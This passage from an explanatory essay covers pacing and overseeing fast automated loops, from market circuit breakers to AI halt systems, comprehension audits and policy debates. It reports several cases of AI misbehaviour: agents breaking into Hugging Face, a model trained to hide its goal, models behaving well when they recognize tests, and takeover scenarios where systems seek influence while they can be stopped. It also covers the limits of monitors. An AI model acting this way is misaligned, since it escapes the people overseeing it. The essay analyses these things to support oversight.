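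Limits can also interfere with one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceiling pulled prices toward it six times as strongly when the whole market was within 3% of its circuit breaker. In the United States, exchanges paused individual shares and funds 1,278 times on 24 August 2015. Many of the funds held shares that had paused or not yet opened, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

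*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a fixed level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. Traders could still try to anticipate the halt, but no single price would trigger it.

### Trading in batches

Besides pausing trading in an emergency, exchanges can slow ordinary trading by using batch auctions. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a program that reacts a fraction of a millisecond sooner gets the trade. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a second, and then executing them all at one price.

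In continuous trading, a program that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals wins every race to react to news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, its speed matters only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, which happens 0.1% of the time. Otherwise all the programs get their orders in on time and compete on price.

Budish and colleagues supported their argument with data on two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved first, a fast trader could profit from the gap between them. Firms spent heavily to be faster than one another, and the typical gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from it hardly changed.

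This is a good argument against the race for speed, but batch auctions may not prevent a crash. A program with a bad selling rule would still follow it, and programs could still pass contracts back and forth once a second. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading would have spanned 2,700 one-second auctions. An exchange that adopts batch auctions alone may also lose customers to faster exchanges. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches for years, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

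Delays can also have unexpected effects. When American regulators allowed one exchange to delay orders by 350 microseconds, Neil Johnson, who had studied the mini flash crashes, warned that nobody understood how this would affect the wider market. According to *Sub-second system seizures* (2017), he had found that natural delays in the network already sometimes coincide and cause extreme behaviour.

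The delay formula shows why this worry is reasonable. Slowing every part of a loop in proportion changes only its pace, but delaying just the corrections adds cycles of delay, so a previously safe gain may cause growing swings. The exchange in question, IEX, has used its delay since 2016 without an obvious disaster. But it handles only a few per cent of American share trading, so its record is weak evidence of what would happen if every exchange added a different delay. Batch auctions carry less of this risk if exchanges hold them at the same times.

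### Halting an AI system

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, describes how the system works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it can alert staff or pause the job itself. A paused job fails a permission check the next time it requests more output. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions for a short time before checking them again, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

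If the control system breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every job it covers loses permission to continue. OpenAI can accept this because stopping a research job loses only some work.

Thirty-five seconds is still a long time when many agents are working at once. If 1,200 agents each act every five seconds, they can take another 8,400 actions before the halt is complete. Cutting off a model's output also can't retrieve data the model has already sent or stop an ordinary program it has started on someone else's computer.

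The bigger weakness is that the 35 seconds are measured from the decision to intervene, so they leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A faster halt would have made almost no difference to that delay. Better monitoring might have shortened it, so the automatic pause is probably more important than the speed of the switch. But with an automatic pause, people rely on one model to recognize when another has gone wrong.

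### Delaying the next model

The loop in which AI helps to build better AI is much slower, so a company can delay it by weeks. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

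Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed by the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so a model that starts training in January can use ideas that were not ready in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

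The estimate shows that pausing one stage of the loop barely slows the whole loop. Anthropic wanted the six-week delay to work on security and alignment, and it can still use the time for that even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would have.

A waiting period before each new model may do more. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland estimates that waiting this long throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, Lifland expects it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three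 and a half to five months.

A company that always works with the AI model it had two weeks earlier starts out about two weeks behind. The older model slows its research a little, which delays its next model, so the lag grows. These estimates come from modeling a process nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The comparison between the two kinds of delay is more believable than any of the dates.

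Competition is the hardest problem for this approach, because a company that waits alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and the world then gains little time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down but considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

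### Limits that machines enforce

Where people can't slow a loop, they can decide in advance what it must not do and have a machine enforce that decision. In one of the most expensive software errors in history, Knight Capital accumulated unwanted shares in an account that had a $2 million limit. According to the SEC's order, that limit wasn't connected to any automatic control. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second, so enforcing it would have kept the loss small.

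A limit has to allow for the time it takes to stop the system. Suppose a company can tolerate €10,000 of unwanted purchases by its AI agents. The agents can spend up to €200 a second, and halting them takes 35 seconds. They could spend another €7,000 during the halt, so the limit must trigger the halt at €3,000.

Limits also save people's attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that people review only the decisions that need human judgement. For example, an agent might be free to edit files in a test copy of a program but need permission to delete customer data. Someone who used to receive 60 requests a day might then receive three and have time to read each one.

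A limit on an automated system covers only what its author thought to restrict. A ceiling of €500 per purchase won't stop an agent from making a hundred purchases of €499. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that a machine that follows preset rules depends on people's flexible judgement in conditions those rules don't cover.

The machine may not hand over control at that point, though designers often assume it will. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls this assumption misleading in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A system may not recognize a situation it cannot handle, and even if it does, it needs an explicit rule for handing over. In a fatal crash in 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A rule to alert the driver to unavoidable obstacles would not have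 helped, because the software had not detected one.

The people who inherit a limit may also not know what it assumes. The engineer who chose €3,000 knows that the figure assumes a halt takes 35 seconds and the agents spend no more than €200 a second. Two years later, the agents may spend ten times as fast, and the staff who inherited the limit may know only that it has never caused trouble. They may be afraid to change it, as programmers were afraid to change the military systems Weizenbaum described.

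The people operating a system may know even less. Boeing gave its 737 MAX aircraft software called MCAS, a protective limit that worked at machine speed and pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. Pilots had received little information about MCAS. When the sensor was faulty, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots' lack of information seems a better explanation than too much trust. The EDPS gives the crashes as an example of relying too much on automation, but by its own account the pilots distrusted the software.

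Machine-enforced limits still require somebody to understand the system, but they give that work to designers and managers, who have months, instead of an operator who has seconds to decide. To keep this advantage, a company has to record why each limit is set where it is, test whether it still works, and tell operators what they will see when it takes effect.

### Friction, practice and planted errors

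Other proposals are meant to maintain the operator's own understanding. Mitchell and colleagues suggest making approval harder at important moments. The operator might have to write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?"

In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who were just shown the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed too many.

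Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Many customers choosing between two coding agents will probably pick the one that interrupts them less. Interruptions can also become routine, and someone who has answered the same question 40 times may start pasting in an old reply.

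Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. In the studies of skill loss, pilots' hand-flying held up better than their thinking skills, so a programmer may gain more from diagnosing a broken program unaided than from typing routine code. This practice takes time from the work that AI was supposed to speed up, and it can't give people experience of faults nobody has imagined.

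An employer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in their work. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise but much more informative than the number of approvals. If the result is poor, the employer can give the reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

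The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot the tests. This is difficult when the real errors are unfamiliar. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

### How much understanding is enough?

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least a person must understand about a task to oversee it meaningfully and remain accountable for it. A person below this threshold can still operate the controls but can't judge when to use them.

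The threshold is the ability to check a result, reconstruct how it came about, and recognize when the system is outside its proper range. A software developer doesn't need to remember every command, but must be able to reason about what the program should always do and how it might fail. Lin and colleagues distinguish these abilities from automation bias, which is about how people behave at the moment of decision. A sceptical reviewer may reject many suggestions and still be unable to find out what went wrong, while someone who accepts too much on an ordinary day may be able to work out the problem in an emergency.

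This distinction is useful because a warning not to trust the machine won't help someone who lacks the knowledge to check it. The claim that oversight often collapses suddenly at a threshold is less convincing. A gradual loss of ability can look sudden if the ability is rarely needed. Suppose one case in 1,000 is abnormal and the AI handles all the others correctly. If a reviewer's ability to resolve abnormal cases falls steadily from 90% to 30%, the overall error rate rises only from 0.01% to 0.07%. Few managers would notice until the reviewer mishandled a serious case, and they would then think oversight had just collapsed.

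If there is a real threshold of understanding, an organization needs to find it and stay above it. If the decline is gradual, any minimum is a choice about how much risk to accept, and the organization should measure understanding regularly instead of waiting for a warning sign.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues have turned this idea into a detailed procedure for companies that build advanced AI. Independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. The staff must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

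The standard is demanding but possible to meet. Staff must thoroughly understand the design, how the software works and the decisions behind it, and be reasonably familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. No individual has to know everything, as long as someone in the group can explain each important part.

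If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its staff can show that they understand the work. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues insist that no individual should be penalized for a failure, because that would give staff a reason to hide what they don't know. They also hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more, and they cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable showed less automation bias.

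Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many audits are enough. Let *f* be the share of the work that would fail an audit. If auditors pick pieces at random, each has a chance of 1 − *f* of passing, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability *p*, they need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ p, or (1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *f*) ≤ ln(1 − *p*). Because ln(1 − *f*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

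n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

With a failure rate of 25% and a desired detection probability of 99%, this is ln(0.01)/ln(0.75) = 4.605/0.2877, or just over 16, so the auditors need 17 audits. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
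| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A large company could afford seventeen audits a quarter. The number needed hardly depends on the company's size, because the formula uses the failure rate and not the amount of work. This is a big advantage as AI produces more and more work.

The formula works for widespread ignorance but not for a rare, dangerous gap. If staff fail to understand only 1% of the work, 17 random audits have about a 16% chance of finding any of it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some cases because they look risky, such as those where people have stopped commenting on code. Passing all 17 audits doesn't prove much either, because there is about a one in 20 chance of that happening even if 16% of the work would fail.

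The calculation also assumes that an auditor never passes a group that should fail. If auditors recognize only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17. Auditors may miss failures because staff cram before the meeting or give fluent answers that hide poor understanding. An auditor who depends on the company for money or access may also prefer to overlook failures.

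Bodkin and colleagues say that there is no real-world experience with comprehension audits and that the grading rules are immature. They propose a pilot in which failing an audit would not yet restrict the company. Such a pilot should also check whether teams that pass are better at finding faults, because people can explain a design well and still miss an error in it.

### Checking results without following the work

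People often trust results they could not have produced. A shopkeeper can check that a locksmith's key opens the door without knowing how to cut one. If people could check AI's work this way, they could let it work faster than they can follow and examine only its output.

Mathematics has the strictest form of checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Even if the proof is a million lines long and was written by an AI that nobody trusts, the theorem is true as stated if the kernel accepts the proof and the axioms are sound.

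The same method works for software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers, but about six years of computing time revealed no incorrect translations in the formally verified parts of a compiler called CompCert. This is strong evidence that proofs can remove errors that ordinary testing leaves behind.

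A proof about a program guarantees only the property that was proved. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of customers, and requires a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would meet this requirement, because an empty list is in alphabetical order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. This kind of omission is easy to see in a one-line requirement but much harder to find in a 50-page specification, which an AI may also have written.

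*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proofs, such as the surrounding software. Similarly, a proof that a thermostat switches off the heating when its sensor reads 25 degrees doesn't cover a sensor stuck at 19. For most of what people want from AI, such as a fair hiring decision or a good research plan, nobody knows how to write down a complete requirement.

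AI reviewers can examine this less formal work. Even in 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that models trained to criticize code found more bugs than people paid to review it. The models also reported more problems that did not exist than the reviewers did. People working with a model reported fewer of these false problems than models working alone, and found about as many real bugs.

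The AI reviewer itself remains unchecked. When it approves a change, it may have missed a fault, possibly because it has the same blind spot as the model that wrote the code. A company can also use planted errors to test the reviewer. If it plants 200 faults and the reviewer finds 190, the company has some evidence of how well the reviewer handles faults of that kind. It learns little about faults nobody thought to plant, or about a model that behaves well because it has recognized a test. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can support human understanding but shouldn't replace it unless someone proves that AI review is adequate. Defenders of AI review could reply that human review has never been proven adequate either.

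Interpretability researchers study a model's internals instead of its output, trying to identify which internal patterns represent which ideas and how those patterns affect what the model does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

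The result is encouraging, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the researchers knew the right answer. If an investigation of a new model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the tools may have missed it. Interpretability can also explain one part of a model correctly and leave the rest unexplained. For now, it is better for confirming a specific suspicion than for showing that a model is safe.

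### Duties in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely. For some uses of biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

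These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Even after those dates, Article 14 will not cover some of the fastest loops, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading and the Act exempts military systems.

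The article's account of what overseers need is sensible, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how much overseers must understand. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision. Even if a provider supplies a stop button and a clear manual, the employer can still give the overseer only seven seconds per case.

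Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent or a contract requires the decision. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human review the case, and can contest the result.

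In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to use a nominal reviewer to escape this rule. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EDPS similarly recommends treating a system as if it decided by itself whenever people rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a risk assessment tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but frequently followed the tool.

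### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency criticized for using an unreliable algorithm can answer that a human makes the final decision, then keep the algorithm while the reviewer takes the blame for its errors.

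The evidence for the first part is strong, though not uniform. In one study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. If trained specialists have this problem with images they read every day, a hurried official is unlikely to do better with an unexplained risk score.

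The second part is harder to test, because we can't see which systems agencies would have rejected if nobody had promised human review. Some of them would probably have gone ahead with no review. A reviewer can also know things the system doesn't, for example that an applicant's income record is wrong. This makes human review more valuable as a way to appeal than as a check on every decision.

Green wants an agency to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the task, and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to examine and reject that case. He does not propose removing people. Planted errors and comprehension audits could supply some of the agency's evidence, but they can't settle whether the government should use the algorithm at all.

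Britain's 2020 school exam grades illustrate his point. After the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of the grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Students protested in the streets, and the government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after the first results came out.

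## Optimistic and pessimistic views of where this leads society

Britain dropped its exam algorithm after four days because the students it harmed could see what it had done, knew whom to blame and could embarrass a government that wanted their parents' votes. Optimists about AI expect societies to keep correcting mistakes in this way. Pessimists expect the corrections to come too late, or fear that those in power will no longer need to listen. Many people between these camps think the outcome depends on what companies and governments do in the next few years.

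### Benefits that build on one another

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, welcomes the reinforcing loops that worry other people. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that AI helps researchers build better AI, and that the money it earns pays for data centres that run more of it. Robots may one day build most new robots. If every robot helped build one more each year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years.

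Altman thinks this will feel manageable, because people get used to each step before the next one comes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also a world that gets rich so fast that it can consider policies it could never afford before. For this to go well, he says, developers must first solve alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long term. They must then spread access to AI widely so that no company or country has too much of it. He calls social media feeds an existing failure of alignment, because they keep people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run.

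The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers things will be fine, when by default they won't be. This seems fair, because most of Altman's essay describes life after someone has solved alignment, and he gives little reason to expect a solution before superintelligence arrives. He also understates how hard past transitions were. He cites the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people soon find new things to do. Society did adapt, but many workers died before they saw much benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen has estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

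Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is more careful about speed, asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what then limits progress. In biology, cells take days to grow and human trials take years, however clever the researcher. But he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a general editing tool.

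Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments still take time. He answers the objection that clinical trials would hold everything up by arguing that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the highly effective mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

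That is a decent answer for medicine, where a trial can show whether a drug works before millions of people take it. It is harder to extend to society as a whole, because nobody can run such a trial on a new kind of economy. Amodei presents the essay as a sketch of what happens if everything goes right, so it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

Both men still have hopes for AI, but they have since become more cautious and now doubt that the loop will run at a safe speed if companies simply compete. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He still believes AI could cure most major diseases within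 5 to 10 years, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Prospering without understanding

An older reason for optimism is that people have never understood the systems they live in. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a large tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, though few of them have heard of the mine. This balancing feedback works without anyone seeing the whole system. Hayek thought no central planner could do as well, because a planner could never collect everything those manufacturers know about their own factories.

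If Hayek is right, people who insist on understanding every AI loop are asking for a level of understanding that no one has ever had of a modern economy. Chin and colleagues take the related position that humanity does not need direct control over AI systems, as long as people can still reliably get what they care about, such as food.

But Hayek's manufacturers understand their own factories and can refuse to buy. His argument shows that a society can do well when nobody understands the whole and people run the parts, but it doesn't cover a society where machines run the parts too. If AI systems did most of the buying and selling, the price of tin could still settle smoothly while depending very little on what people need.

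### Change at the pace of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They expect neither a golden age nor a catastrophe soon. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

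If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the problem of delay goes away. A hospital that takes five years to introduce a diagnostic system can use that time to find the system's faults. They would therefore put resilience first, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

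So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on the economy, roughly as their distinction between invention and adoption would lead one to expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effects on GDP or employment yet, even though AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

Other events of 2026 fit less well. A company that invents a better way to do AI research can adopt it the next day, without having to persuade an outside institution such as a hospital board, so adoption causes little delay in the loop that matters most for the speed of progress. AI systems can also harm organizations that never adopted them. Hugging Face never chose to use the agents that broke into its servers, and a bank that takes ten years to adopt AI may face attackers who use it in the first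 year.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI could eventually do everything a person can do. He sees no reason why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train AI on the recordings. An AI this capable would remove some of the bottlenecks, because it could help firms reorganize faster, but others would remain, such as courts and parliaments, which are slow partly on purpose.

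Concern about speed extends beyond AI companies. Guggenheim reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They described this as a possibility rather than a forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor have adjusted their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organization that will measure progress towards such self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that institutions need serious reform. In their first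 tests, agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

This change is bigger than it may look, because in 2025 they rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for one, whereas now they want early warning of it. They still make their argument about bottlenecks, but they now allow an exception, which their opponents think is about to apply.

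They also point out that AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and critics who want to stop them often share the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whom they cite as an example, since he spends much of his essay on obstacles. But this shared belief does explain why the two sides argue so much about the models and so little about how to test drugs faster or make courts harder to overwhelm.

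### Buying time

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that later had more than 1,350 signatures, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories see a real risk that automated AI research will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

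In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz calls the employees' letter very good and credits its careful wording, which separates preparing to intervene from intervening now and doesn't spell out how bad things could get. That wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret, because someone may want the ability to slow AI development without wanting to use it today. The letter therefore doesn't show how many signatories would accept an actual slowdown.

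They turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Suppose two companies each choose between racing and going slowly. If both go slowly, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 2, because the race is dangerous. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company gains one more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gains 2 instead of 3. With a fine of 2 for racing, each would gain more by going slowly, whatever its rival did. But a regulator can fine only what it can detect, so Amodei's plan starts by placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

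Amodei also believes that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He accepts the old objection that nobody would have known what to do with a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter, but today's models do show them. In his November essay, he argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. Horvitz and West's warning that AI is moving beyond human comprehension is likewise conditional on those choices.

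A year or two might not be enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on every company's speed could benefit the one in front. Amodei can be sincere about the danger and still have an interest in the remedy, which is a weak reason to let the race continue but a good reason for a public authority to set the pace.

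Others want to go further, and in October 2025 a group that included the actor Stephen Fry called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Fry said it would be a power "that we could neither understand nor control" (Fortune, 2025). Groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. A coalition that broad will find it easier to agree that humans should stay in charge than to agree on what this requires.

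### Loops that stop needing people

Some pessimists expect a gradual failure rather than a machine uprising. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes one that nobody would notice on any particular day. Machines learn best where someone can measure success, so it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As such systems take over more decisions, the numbers keep improving while the things they were supposed to represent get worse. Reported crime could fall, for example, because residents have given up calling the police. Regulators and journalists might not notice, because they rely on similar numbers.

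Christiano's other scenario is more sudden. Some systems learn to seek influence because doing so helps them score well in training. They behave well as long as people can stop them. Then a shock such as a war causes many of them to fail at once, and by then people depend on too many of them to recover.

An obvious objection to the slow scenario is that bad measures are not new and people do notice them. Parents complain, for example, when a school teaches only what is on the test. Christiano thinks noticing them gets harder as machines get better at managing what people see. That is plausible, but machines could also improve the measurements. An AI system could interview thousands of residents about crimes they never reported, which no police department can afford to do today. Christiano is also far from certain of disaster. In 2023 he estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages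 its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover, while warning that such numbers are rough.

Parents' complaints work only if somebody has a reason to listen. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reason could disappear. States and companies treat people tolerably partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, and 20% from firms run almost entirely by AI. A tax strike that halves the people's share would cost the government 40% of its revenue. If those firms supplied 80% instead, the same strike would cost it 10%.

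The loops then strengthen one another. Firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that let them replace more workers, who then have less money and influence to object with. Culture may also drift if machines produce most of what people read and adapt it to whatever spreads best. Each step could make sense for whoever takes it, and none of this requires an AI that seeks power. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words that Chin and colleagues quote from the paper.

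Still, plenty of people have power without being needed for their labour. Pensioners do no paid work, but politicians court their votes. Shareholders own companies they don't work for. Norway remained a democracy after oil revenue made its government much less dependent on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and that pensioners rely on judges, police officers and civil servants whom the state still needs. So laws and institutions can protect people who aren't economically useful, at least while they are a minority. Nobody knows whether that protection would last if almost everyone were in that position. AI has had no large effect on employment so far, so the loop through the economy has barely started. That gives critics a reason for doubt, and it leaves time to strengthen those institutions.

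### Losing control all at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think there will be no such gradual decline to manage. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour looks right rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce that behaviour in training. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food because it contained energy, but humans then invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence with similarly skewed goals would seek resources that people need to live, and would have reason to stop people from interfering, even if it didn't hate anyone.

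Yudkowsky and Soares think this is fatal because it removes the feedback loop that lets engineers learn from failure. Bridges fell down until people worked out how to build them. But if an AI is capable of defeating humanity, the first serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it, so all the testing has to happen earlier, on weaker systems that may behave differently. They therefore want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips.

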